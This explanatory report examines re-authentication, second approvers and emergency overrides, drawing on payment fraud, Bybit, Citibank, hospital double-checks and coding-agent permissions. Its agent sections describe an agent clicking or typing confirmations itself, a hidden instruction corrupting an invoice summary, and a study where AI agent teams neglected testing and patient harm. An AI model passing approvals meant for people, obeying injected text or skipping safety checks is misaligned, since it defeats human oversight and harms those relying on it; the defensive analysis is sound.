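This isn't a controlled comparison. Some of the gap could, for example, come from where people were paying, since online card payments had 13 times the fraud rate of in-person payments. But banks may skip strong authentication on online payments they judge to be low-risk, which should lower the fraud rate in the unauthenticated group. That group still had the higher rate, so the checks probably do stop a good deal of card fraud.

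Among credit transfers, which send money directly from one bank account to another, however, authenticated transfers had the higher fraud rate. The EBA and ECB attribute this to the kinds of transfer involved. Banks often skip authentication when customers move money between their own accounts or when companies use their own secure payment systems, and fraudsters have little reason or opportunity to attack these transfers. So the figures don't show that authentication increases fraud, or how much fraud it prevents.

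Credit-transfer fraud grew by 24% to €2.5 billion in 2024, and the whole increase came from fraudsters manipulating payers into sending the money. Losses to manipulation rose from roughly €1.3 billion in 2023 to €1.85 billion, or from 65% to 74% of the total. All other credit-transfer fraud fell slightly, from about €0.7 billion to €0.65 billion.

Strong authentication may well have pushed criminals from stealing logins to deceiving account holders, but three years of totals aren't enough to prove it. Scams may have grown for other reasons, such as the use of social networks to find and groom victims.

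Deceived customers can still pass re-authentication because they are who they claim to be. Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn as scams overtake security controls* (2025) calls this the blind spot of strong authentication. Customers bore about 85% of credit-transfer fraud losses in 2024, compared with 38% of card fraud losses.

The law may be starting to distinguish authentication from authorisation. The EBA and ECB acknowledge that, as legal discussion has developed, nobody can automatically assume that an authenticated payment was also authorised.

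Under an exemption for trusted payees, a customer authenticates once to put a payee on a list, and later transfers to that payee can go through without another check. These transfers had a higher fraud rate than credit transfers as a whole. If the manager authenticated to add the supplier's new account to the list, the fraudster could send a second invoice next month and face even less friction.

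### A stolen iPhone and an hour's wait

Apple's Stolen Device Protection combines authentication with a delay to defend against a thief who has the phone and knows its passcode. MacRumors describes thieves who watched people enter their passcodes in public and then stole their phones. With the passcode, they could empty bank accounts, steal passwords and make the phone untraceable.

Until then, the passcode had served as a fallback when a face or fingerprint scan failed. Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* explains that the feature removes this fallback for some actions when the phone is away from familiar places, such as home or work. Using saved passwords, for instance, then requires a face or fingerprint scan. Changing the Apple Account password or the phone's passcode takes longer:

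1. The user passes a face or fingerprint scan.
2. The user waits an hour.
3. The user passes a second scan, and only then can make the change.

The first scan stops a thief who has only the passcode. The hour between scans gives the owner time to use another device to mark the phone as lost. The second scan should also help if a robber forces the owner to pass the first, because the robber would have to hold the owner for an hour. Apple (2025) argues that a thief can't complete all the steps.

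With Apple's version, the change doesn't happen if nobody returns for the second scan, whereas a large withdrawal held under Singapore's rule goes ahead if nobody acts. A firm could copy Apple's version by requiring the manager to touch a security key when the supplier's bank details change and again the next day. That would stop someone who had only ten minutes at the manager's desk, but it wouldn't stop the forged email if the manager still believed it, because the manager would touch the key both times.

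Apple left gaps in the protection for convenience. The passcode still works for Apple Pay purchases, and the extra steps don't apply in familiar places unless the owner turns them on. Some places where the owner regularly uses the phone count as familiar, and these might include a favourite bar. Apple's published guidance contains no figures on how many thefts the feature has defeated.

Honest users sometimes have to wait too. USNH's *Mobile*, a help page for the University System of New Hampshire, asks people to turn the protection off at least an hour before bringing in an iPhone for support. Otherwise, staff may have to wait an hour before they can do routine tasks such as signing out of an account. Turning the protection off away from familiar places also triggers the delay, which prevents a thief from avoiding the wait that way.

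### When an agent has the keyboard

An agent that operates a computer can read the screen, move the pointer and type. If it works in the manager's browser, its requests come from the same session as the manager's, so the bank has no reliable way to tell them apart. A click on "approve" therefore doesn't show that a person gave approval.

Typed confirmation is no better as evidence, because the agent can read the required phrase and type it. It might do so without intending to deceive, treating the dialog as just another form to fill in to finish its task.

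Some login checks have the same weakness. An agent that controls the manager's computer but not the manager's phone might be able to pass them alone.

| Check | Could the agent pass it alone? |
|---|---|
| Clicking "approve" | Yes |
| Typing a phrase from the screen | Yes |
| Entering a password saved in the browser | Often |
| Entering a code sent by email | Yes, if it can open the inbox |
| Touching a security key | No |
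| Giving a fingerprint on the manager's phone | No |

A security key is a small device that holds a secret the computer can't read. The website sends the key a random number, the person touches the key, and the key signs the number with its secret. The website can then verify the signature to confirm that someone just touched the key. The agent can request a signature but can't touch the key. A PIN typed on the computer adds much less protection, since an agent that has seen it could type it too.

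Most security keys have no screen, however. The manager can tell that a touch is needed but has to rely on the computer to find out what for. If the agent has opened the £48,000 payment while the manager thinks they are logging in to their email, the touch will approve the payment.

A separate phone can solve this problem if the bank sends the payment details to it directly. The manager then sees the amount and the account as the bank received them, not as the agent described them. With dynamic linking, the code works only for that payment. This is good evidence that a person approved the payment, provided the agent can't control the phone. Some people now let agents read their messages or mirror their phone on their computer, and either could put both devices back under the agent's control.

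Requiring a person to touch a security key also breaks automated work. Nobody is there to touch the key when a program backs up a database at three in the morning, so companies issue long-lived tokens that work without a touch. They could limit these tokens to routine work and require a person to log in again before a deletion like the one at Railway.

### Standards for approving an agent's actions

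Several existing standards can supply parts of re-authentication. One is the OpenID Foundation's standard for client-initiated backchannel authentication, finished in 2021, which lets a program ask a login service to contact the user on another device. The agent's software can wait while the manager's phone shows the request. The program can also supply a short message that appears on both devices to help the manager match the prompt with the action. But if the agent writes that message, the message is no more trustworthy than the description in an ordinary approval prompt.

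Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension from 2023, lets a program request narrower permissions. The program can ask to send a stated sum to a named payee at a particular account, instead of asking for a broad permission such as "purchase". Together with the standard by Bertocci and Campbell, the extension would let a bank require both a recent login and approval of the specific payment.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. If the user is present, they sign a cart mandate that fixes the items and the price. If they want the agent to buy something later, they sign an intent mandate that sets limits such as a maximum price. Merchants and banks can check the signatures afterwards and see what the user agreed to.

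A signed cart mandate shows that the user approved one purchase, while a signed intent mandate shows only that the user set some limits and left the agent to decide what fits them. An instruction to pay suppliers up to £50,000 each would cover the forged invoice, even though the manager had never seen it. For a high-stakes payment, a firm should want the user to approve the final details.

European law may affect which devices banks can use for such approvals. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the agreed text requires strong authentication to be free and not to depend solely on a smartphone. Banks would therefore need to give customers without a smartphone another way to approve an agent's payments.

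### What repeated logins do to people

Even a quick login interrupts the work around it. Sasse, Steves and colleagues (2014), in *The Great Authentication Fatigue*, asked 23 employees of a US government organisation to record every login for a day, then interviewed them. The employees had rearranged their work to log in less often. Some had stopped using certain devices or services, or dropped new ideas that would have meant more trouble with logins. The study is small and mostly concerns passwords, which take longer than a fingerprint, but it shows that logins can disrupt work beyond the seconds they take.

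Authentication can take little time. *It's a Hard Lock Life* (Harbach et al., 2014) followed 52 smartphone users for a month and found that unlocking took about 2.9% of the time they spent on their phones. People with a secure lock thought it unnecessary in about a quarter of situations. They saw a relevant risk of someone watching them enter the code in only 11 of 3,410 situations. Stolen Device Protection guards against that risk, and the risk's rarity is a good argument for Apple's decision to limit the extra steps to a few serious actions.

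Attackers can also exploit repeated prompts. In September 2022, an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password kept trying to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor eventually accepted one. Bertocci and Campbell warn of a related risk, that a malicious service could abuse their standard to trigger login prompts.

Microsoft responded to such attacks by making people type a number from the login screen into their phone. In May 2023, it began requiring this for all users of its authenticator app's push notifications. The step catches careless taps well because only the real login screen displays the number, so someone who isn't trying to log in has nothing to type.

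Agents make unwanted prompts harder to recognise. When people make their own payments, a request they didn't trigger is a warning sign. A manager whose agent works in the background gets such requests all day, so a fraudster's request would look much like the others. The firm could make unexpected prompts suspicious again by having the manager open the bank's app at set times to deal with waiting payments and refuse any prompt that arrives in between.

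## Whether a second approver adds an independent check

A security key can show that the finance manager approved the £48,000 payment, but not that the approval was right. The usual remedy is to require a second person, such as the finance director, to agree, so that a forged invoice must get past both of them. The benefit depends on whether the director would notice what the manager overlooked.

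### Makers, reviewers and key holders

Banks often use a procedure called maker and checker. One employee, the maker, enters a payment, and another, the checker, compares it with the paperwork and releases it. The software prevents anyone from doing both with the same login.

In code review, a developer on a software team proposes a change, and the hosting service can block it from being merged into the main version of the code until a colleague approves it.

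Cryptocurrency firms often split control of their money among several people. A multi-signature wallet pays out only after a set number of them have each signed the transaction with their own key.

These procedures differ in what the second person sees. A code reviewer can read the change itself, and a payment checker may have the original invoice. A key holder may have only a short description on a screen, which is roughly what someone approving an agent's request gets.

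Agents can also reduce the number of people involved without anyone deciding to. Suppose a clerk used to enter invoices and the manager released them. If an agent takes over from the clerk, the accounts software still records a maker and a checker, but only one person has looked at the payment. Adding the finance director as a second approver may only restore the two people the firm had before. Software teams lose a second person in the same way when a developer asks an agent for a change and then approves it as the reviewer.

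### Multiplying the misses

If a manager misses a share p of harmful requests and a director misses a share q, the share that both miss is pq only if their errors are independent.

Two approvers who never speak to each other can still make correlated errors, because some forgeries are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of all forgeries are clumsy and half are skilful, and each approver misses 1% of the clumsy ones and 19% of the skilful ones. Each approver then misses 10% overall, and multiplying those rates suggests that 1% of forgeries will get past both. The actual figure is about 1.8%, because both approvers miss 0.01% of the clumsy forgeries and 3.6% of the skilful ones.

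For two people who work separately, the general formula is

P(both miss) = pq + C,

where C is the covariance between their chances of missing each request. It is positive when the requests that tend to fool one person also tend to fool the other. In the worst case, one forgery in ten fools everybody and the rest fool nobody. Each approver still misses 10%, but so do the two together, and the director adds nothing.

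### Adding a weak reviewer to a strong one

In Anthropic's study, 1,053 testers each saw one dangerous command among ordinary prompts, and the company's classifier judged the same commands. Readers can calculate from the published totals how often a tester and the classifier failed on the same command.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
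| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers missed 910 dangerous commands, or 86.4%. If two reviewers each missed commands at that rate independently, both would miss about 75% of them (0.864 × 0.864). A firm would need sixteen such reviewers to catch 90% of dangerous commands. Nobody showed the same prompt to pairs of testers, but real pairs would probably do worse, because some dangerous commands look more harmless than others and both reviewers would tend to miss those.

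The classifier missed 116 commands, or 11.0%. If its errors had been independent of the testers' errors, the testers would have caught about 16 of those. They caught 6, so the two together missed 110, or 10.4%. If each trial counts separately, a number that low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Perhaps the commands the classifier missed also looked the most innocent to people.

The catch rate is 13.6% for a human reviewer alone, 89.0% for the classifier alone, and 89.6% for the two together. Adding a human reviewer to the classifier therefore catches six more commands, but requires someone to read every prompt. That could still be worthwhile if one of those commands would have deleted a company's database.

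But a gain that small is easy to lose. If the classifier's designers relied on the human reviewer and made the classifier slightly more permissive, raising its miss rate from 11.0% to 11.7%, the pair would let through more dangerous commands than the original classifier did alone.

The protection also depends on who makes the final decision. The calculation assumes that either the person or the classifier can stop a command. Suppose instead that people see only the commands the classifier has blocked, and can overrule it. The testers approved 800 of those. With the 116 that the classifier allowed, 916 dangerous commands would run, slightly more than if people had reviewed everything without a classifier. The testers didn't know which commands the classifier had blocked, and real users would probably take more care if they knew. Even so, a firm that lets the weaker reviewer overrule the stronger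 one could lose most of its protection.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before a patient gets it, but the evidence for this practice is thin.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with a single check and 2.12 with a double check. That is 29% fewer errors, or one prevented for every 1,160 or so medicines given, and the researchers doubted that so small an effect mattered clinically. A second nurse who checked independently and missed one error in ten should have removed far more than 29% of the errors.

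A later systematic review found insufficient evidence that double-checking is linked to fewer errors than single-checking. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, which summarises that review, reports that most of the comparisons didn't define or measure the independence of the second check. The review's finding could therefore mean that independent checks don't reduce errors, or that hardly anyone did them.

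Observations on wards support the second explanation. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites work by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses followed the double-checking rule more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. Most were primed, meaning the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse. For example, the first nurse might hold up a syringe and say what is in it, leaving the second to agree. Primed checks did not significantly reduce errors. So few checks were independent that we can't learn much from these observations about how well independent checks work.

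Nurses have understandable reasons for priming each other. In the paediatric units described in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, two registered nurses had to sign for each medicine. There weren't enough staff or time for two separate checks, so nurses used primed checks to get both signatures. The researchers call these checks "performative at best". One nurse asked why an unchanged dose that had been right on Wednesday needed the whole process again. A finance director who has countersigned the same supplier's invoices for three years might ask the same thing.

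Staff can also be good at spotting hazards and still neglect the formal check. In the simulation reported in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants identified or avoided a median of six out of eight problems but completed a median of only one of the seven double-check steps. The most common step was checking the dose, which 48% did.

More encouragingly, *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses* reports a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking. The comparison wasn't randomised, though, and a missing dose may be easier to notice than a wrong one.

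After the first nurse has prepared a dose, the recommended independent check is for a second nurse to go back to the original order, work out what the patient should get, and compare that with the medicine before looking at the first nurse's checking. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, says two people working this way are unlikely to make the same mistake. That is sensible for arithmetic and labels, but if the doctor ordered the wrong drug, both nurses could check it perfectly and still give it.

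### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Citibank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, passing on Revlon's payments to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, it meant to send them about $7.8 million in interest but sent nearly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money.

The trial court found in February 2021 that the bank's software could make this interest payment only by processing it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. To keep the principal from leaving the bank, staff had to fill in three fields on the screen to direct it to an internal account, but they filled in only one.

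The payment needed three people: a maker to enter it, a checker to review it, and a senior manager to give final approval. All three believed that the one field was enough to send the principal to the internal account, and the manager said it was going there. The software then warned that money would leave the bank and prompted for confirmation. Some money was supposed to leave, and the warning didn't give the amount, so it was consistent with both the correct payment and the disastrous one.

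The three approvers shared a false belief about how the software worked, and each checked the screen against that belief. A fourth approver with the same training would very likely have approved the payment too. Someone who knew nothing about the three fields but compared the total about to leave the bank with the interest due would have found it more than a hundred times too large.

Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. The trial court let them, ruling that the transfer had validly paid off Revlon's debt. An appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022. According to Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win in $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022), the appeals court called the result a "huge windfall" and noted that the debt wasn't yet due. The judges also thought the transfer was unusual enough to have alerted the lenders to a mistake. Citibank's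 three approvers had not stopped the transfer, and the bank got its remedy from a court two years later.

### Bybit and the altered screen

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a multi-signature wallet, and several employees approved the thieves' transaction, as the wallet required.

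The MSMT, a group of 11 governments that monitors sanctions on North Korea, gives this sequence in its official report:

1. The attackers targeted a developer at Safe{Wallet}, the company whose software Bybit used for signing, probably by posing as recruiters and sending a fake pre-employment test.
2. Malicious code in the test gave them access to Safe{Wallet}'s internal network and its cloud account.
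3. They changed the web page that Bybit's signers used.
4. The page showed the signers a routine internal transfer, while the transaction they were signing handed over control of the wallet.

Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* describes a forensic examination of three signers' computers. The attackers had added malicious code two days before the theft. It ran only for transactions from certain addresses, including Bybit's, so other customers would have noticed nothing wrong.

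Bybit's signers each had a separate key, but they all relied on the same altered page to see what they were signing. Even if Bybit had required ten signatures, the page could have shown all ten people the same false transfer.

The signers had another source of information, the separate hardware device they used to sign. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved the transaction without verifying its full details on that device. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* suggests other measures, including previewing where a transaction would send the money, reading its raw data instead of the page, and delaying large withdrawals. A preview would have needed to run outside the compromised software, or the attackers could have altered it too.

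Requiring signatures from two companies may not solve the problem. In July 2024, thieves took about $230 million from WazirX, an Indian exchange whose wallet needed three signatures from its own staff and one from Liminal, its wallet service provider. Investigators found no evidence that the attackers had compromised the three WazirX devices. The MSMT reports security researchers' theory that the attackers altered the underlying requests, so the signers authorised a change to the wallet's program when they thought they were approving a transfer. If so, Liminal's signature was not a reliable check on what everyone was signing.

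An agent's summary of the £48,000 invoice could mislead both approvers, as the altered page misled Bybit's signers, because a hidden instruction would need to corrupt only that one summary.

### When everyone expects somebody else to check

A second approver can also make the first one less careful, because people feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. John Darley and Bibb Latané tested it in 1968 by having students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four others.

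Suppose five bystanders each have a 31% chance of helping and decide independently. The chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. A lone bystander is almost exactly as likely to help, so the four extra bystanders make the victim no safer.

The same thing could happen with invoices. A manager who missed one forgery in ten when checking alone might miss two in ten because the director will look at them too. If the director catches half of those, the two of them together still miss one in ten.

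Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found similar behaviour among AI agents. In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient under $1,000. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose which to favour. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders.

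With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a firm can't safely predict how a team will behave from how capable its model is.

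Adding reviewers didn't reliably help. The researchers tried giving each coder a dedicated reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. Coders couldn't finish a piece of work until the reviewer approved it, much as in ordinary code review. Telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either.

The best results came when the manager both wrote down what the whole system had to do to be safe and made one coder responsible for that, with the power to change anyone's work. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of a single agent on every model.

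To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but adjusting for the three behaviours cut the difference to 4 points, which was no longer significant. This result fits diffusion of responsibility well. The link was much weaker for the news recommender, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap on only one model.

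All the agents were versions of Claude, so we can't assume that managers and directors behave as they do. But the study is directly relevant to a firm that wants a second agent to approve the first one's requests. The agents in each team ran on the same model, as two agents from one supplier often will, so a request that misleads one may well mislead the other.

The study also suggests specifying who is responsible for each check. If both approvers are told only to review the payment, each can assume that the other has phoned the supplier, so the instructions could assign that call to the director.

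### Two people in the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. An organisation using one may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, makes a large exception for systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. These are some of the settings where a wrong identification could do the most harm.

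The European Union has postponed the requirement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market before that date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The word "separately" makes this rule stronger than one that only requires two signatures, and it should rule out the primed checks seen among nurses. But the article doesn't say that the two people need different evidence. Two officers could sit in separate rooms, compare the same blurred photograph with the same suggested match, and make the same error. They would probably do better if one had to look for evidence that the person was somewhere else at the time.

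The article doesn't cover an agent that pays invoices, so the firm has to decide for itself whether to involve the director.

### When the director is likely to help

A second approver should help most against failures that affect only one person. If a firm requires a manager and a director to approve a payment, the manager may be tired, click the wrong supplier, have a laptop stolen or take a bribe. None of these makes the director more likely to approve the payment, provided that the director has a separate login and knows what the firm meant to buy. An agent with access to both accounts could give both approvals itself, which would defeat the arrangement.

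A second approver helps much less if the failure lies in something both people rely on, as it did at Citibank and Bybit. Hawaii now requires a second person for a missile alert, but that person would also have been less help if they had heard the same misleading phone call.

For the forged invoice, the firm could give the two approvers different jobs. The manager, who knows the work, confirms that the supplier did it and that the price is right. The director, who never sees the agent's summary or the manager's answer, calls the supplier on the number on file and enters the account details for the software to compare. This takes longer than a countersignature, so the firm should save it for new accounts and large sums.

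The firm could test the arrangement by planting forged invoices and recording each person's decision separately. The director's value as a second check depends on the share of the manager's misses that the director catches, rather than the share of all forgeries the director would catch alone. Suppose each would catch 60 of 100 forged invoices when working alone. If the director catches only 4 of the 40 that the manager misses, 36 still get paid.

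## How emergency overrides and workarounds become routine

Suppose a genuine supplier threatens to walk off a job unless the firm pays a £48,000 invoice that afternoon. The firm requires both the manager and the finance director to approve the payment, but the director is on a long flight. If there is no official way round the rule, the manager may find an unofficial one, such as logging in as the director. Staff at two of four Norwegian hospital trusts had borrowed each other's logins for patient records, according to *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a 2014 report by Riksrevisjonen, the country's national auditor.

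Break-glass access is an emergency override that gives people access they are normally denied and records its use. It is safer than a borrowed password because the firm can see who used it. But if people use the override every day, the original control no longer protects much.

### How break-glass access works

Hospitals have used these overrides for years because they can't predict who will need which patient's record. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, explains that care is hard to fit to strict access rules, and that in a crisis getting the information matters more than privacy. A typical override has four steps:

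1. A doctor tries to open a record that their normal permissions don't cover, and the software warns them.
2. The doctor declares an emergency and gives a reason.
3. The software opens the record for a limited time.
4. Someone responsible checks afterwards whether the doctor needed it.

*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) states that hospitals must do the last step and treat clear misuse as a data breach.

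Companies use the same idea for their cloud services. If the system that checks administrators' logins fails, nobody can log in to repair it, so many companies keep a spare administrator account that doesn't depend on that system. They might lock its security key in a safe and set up an alert for whenever anyone uses the account. Companies have published little about how often they need these accounts, so most of the evidence on overrides comes from hospitals.

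### Genetic reports in Porto

Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues (2006) wrote that the records system at a university hospital in Porto needed overrides because doctors sometimes needed information in situations the access rules hadn't anticipated. The hospital later used break-glass access for reports containing genetic information, which Portuguese law reserves for a defined group of specialists. From May 2009, anyone else who tried to open one saw a warning about the law and the possible consequences, and had to give a reason before continuing.

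*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues) compared the logs from before and after the change.

| Attempts to open genetic reports | Before (18 months) | After (44 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised staff opened the report | 159 | 567 |
| Other staff opened the report | 842 | 3,071 |
| Other staff turned back at the warning | No warning | 2,537 |

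Other staff turned back in 45% of their attempts, a high rate for a warning that anyone could get past. However, most of them closed the browser instead of clicking the button to decline the report. Ferreira and colleagues suspect that some then tried again, so the share of people who went without the report may be smaller.

Staff outside the authorised group opened about 47 reports a month before the change and 70 a month after it. But the number of available reports had nearly tripled, so the warning may still have deterred some staff from opening them.

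The override had also become the usual way to get access. After the change, 91% of attempts came from outside the authorised group. In 40% of overrides, staff chose "urgency" as the reason, and in another 27% they said they belonged, or should belong, to the group. In the rest, they wrote their own reason. About half of these times, they said they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test, an explanation one person gave 124 times.

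A doctor who reads the result of a test they ordered is doing ordinary work. If those explanations were true, the hospital had not given normal access to people who regularly needed the reports, so they had to declare an exception each time.

### Too many exceptions to review

Frequent overrides also make later review much harder. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a hospital records system and found that staff used exceptions too often and too widely to count as exceptions. The log was too large, and the recorded reasons too uninformative, for anyone to audit it properly.

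Yeng and colleagues point out that wide use of break-glass access produces so much data that reviewers struggle to tell by hand which uses were legitimate. If staff at a large hospital used it on 50,000 records and a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the review would take more than 4,000 hours. At the same speed, reviewing the Porto hospital's 70 overrides a month would take about six hours.

The four Norwegian trusts had procedures for checking their logs, but none checked them systematically on its own initiative. They mainly checked when a patient asked. Riksrevisjonen concluded that it would be almost a matter of chance whether a trust discovered staff snooping.

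The reasons staff gave were little help. The preset ones fitted their work poorly, and the software accepted any text as a written reason, even a full stop. An AI agent could write a fluent reason every time, which would make the log longer but no easier to audit. A firm should therefore let only people declare an emergency, and protect the override with something the agent can't supply, such as the touch of a security key.

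### Barcodes on the door frame

An override at least leaves a record that someone skipped the control. With some workarounds, the record looks as if they followed it.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), found that scanning medicines and patients' wristbands could add a good deal more to nurses' work than the slight amount Norman thought it did. They watched nurses, interviewed staff, attended meetings and analysed logs at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006.

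Researchers identified 15 kinds of workaround to barcode checks. Some nurses put copies of patients' barcodes on door frames, carts or clipboards, or wore them on their sleeves. When a nurse scanned a copy, the computer recorded a check of the patient's identity, even if the nurse was at the wrong bedside. Other nurses scanned one package twice instead of scanning two, or muted the alarms to avoid disturbing patients.

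Nurses also used official overrides. In one month at four of the hospitals, they overrode the check for 10.3% of medicines given (31,772 of 307,698) and 4.2% of patient identifications (6,035 of 142,203).

The recorded reasons suggest equipment was a bigger problem than carelessness. A missing or unreadable wristband accounted for 60% of the patient overrides, and dead batteries and other equipment failures accounted for another 22%. For 77% of the medicine overrides, staff reported only that the barcode wouldn't scan. Labels reminding nurses to scan the barcode covered some of the barcodes and made them unreadable.

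Koppel and colleagues found 31 probable causes of workarounds, and found no workarounds that were malicious. They argue that repeating the rules or adding new ones may not help, and that following a policy should nearly always be easier than working around it.

The study didn't measure how many patients got the wrong medicine because of the workarounds. The nurses also knew that researchers were watching, so they may have used fewer workarounds than usual. The scanners did catch errors. In a later year, staff at the four hospitals apparently changed what they were about to do after 23,828 alerts, so removing the check because people worked around it would have been a mistake.

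The problem lasted well beyond the early systems. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) cites a recent observational study that found problems with barcode checks were still widespread. It also describes a nurse who got past a smudged label by copying the medicine's label from the ordering system, so the medicine itself was never checked. The finance manager would similarly defeat an account check by copying the number from the forged email instead of ringing the supplier.

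### An alert that worked and still did harm

Clinicians also ignore many computer warnings about drugs, especially those that seem unimportant. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) tested a warning that was much harder to get past.

The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause serious bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia medical centres to the new alert or to usual practice. The alert was nearly a hard stop, so clinicians couldn't order both drugs just by clicking past it.

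Strom and colleagues counted a case as a success if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of the 194 alerts (57.2%) in the new group, compared with 20 of 148 cases (13.5%) under usual practice.

The university's review board ended the trial early, after six months, because the alert had delayed needed treatment for four patients. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Penn Medicine reports that the delays harmed none of them.

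A count of successes alone could have hidden this problem, because giving up on a drug that the patient urgently needed would also have been counted as a success. Strom and colleagues mainly measured what clinicians ordered, not how many patients bled, so we can't tell from the trial whether the alert prevented more harm than it risked. A firm could make the same error by counting every payment its manager cancels as a prevented fraud.

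The alert was also rare. The two groups together had 342 cases in about six months, roughly one for every six clinicians, so few had much chance to get used to it. The trial is therefore good evidence that rare, strong friction can change what trained people do. Even so, clinicians reordered the drug after 43% of the new alerts.

The hospitals then changed the procedure to make a pharmacist responsible for following up. When someone ordered both drugs, the pharmacist called and decided whether the prescription should change. A firm could similarly have someone in accounts call the manager about a risky payment, so that the manager doesn't have to search for someone who can release it.

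### How users loosen coding agents' permissions

People who use coding agents don't need a workaround, because the software lets them turn many prompts off. Anthropic published these figures for Claude Code as of June 2026:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs and change files.
- 62% of users had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.
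- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

The share of users with an allow rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one allowing programs such as Python, which can run almost any instruction the agent writes. It isn't clear whether those are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone with a rule had removed most of the protection, and in the second, about half had.

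These figures are strong evidence that many people avoid frequent plain prompts, but they don't show that all of them had stopped caring about safety. The 62% includes people who once chose "don't ask again" for a command that runs tests, as well as people who use bypass mode every day. A developer may also use bypass mode in an isolated copy of a project, where the agent can do little damage. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of it.

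The figures also don't show how people would respond to rare, stronger friction, because the users were switching off one-click prompts about routine work. Someone who won't approve thirty harmless commands may still be willing to type a database's name once a month before an agent deletes it. The idea of a compliance budget suggests that removing the harmless prompts would make people more patient with the important one. But a few angry users might still switch off the important one, especially if they first saw it during an outage.

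The drug trial is somewhat encouraging, but its clinicians couldn't turn the alert off in a settings menu. A software company could test whether friction still works when users can disable it by removing routine prompts for everyone and randomly assigning some users a typed confirmation or a hold before irreversible actions. It would need to record how many harmful actions each group stopped, how many users disabled the control, and how many ran the action another way.

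Anthropic's automatic classifier reduces the frequent prompts and also closes some of the gaps that users have opened. While it is running, Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted the classifier because repeated prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. The classifier now blocks something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions, which suggests it has some effect, though the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were harmful.

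### Keeping an exception rare

Four measures could stop an override from becoming routine: giving it an expiry time, reviewing each use soon afterward, making its use visible, and fixing the rule that people keep overriding. The evidence for them is uneven.

An expiry time limits how long an override can do damage. At the University Hospital of North Norway, when one person used an override called "actualised access", the patient's record became available to other staff for 24 hours, including people who weren't treating the patient. The time limit did little good because the override covered too many people. An emergency payment release should therefore cover one payment by one person and then expire. This reduces what a person or agent can do with an old permission, but none of the hospital studies tested whether expiry makes people use overrides less often.

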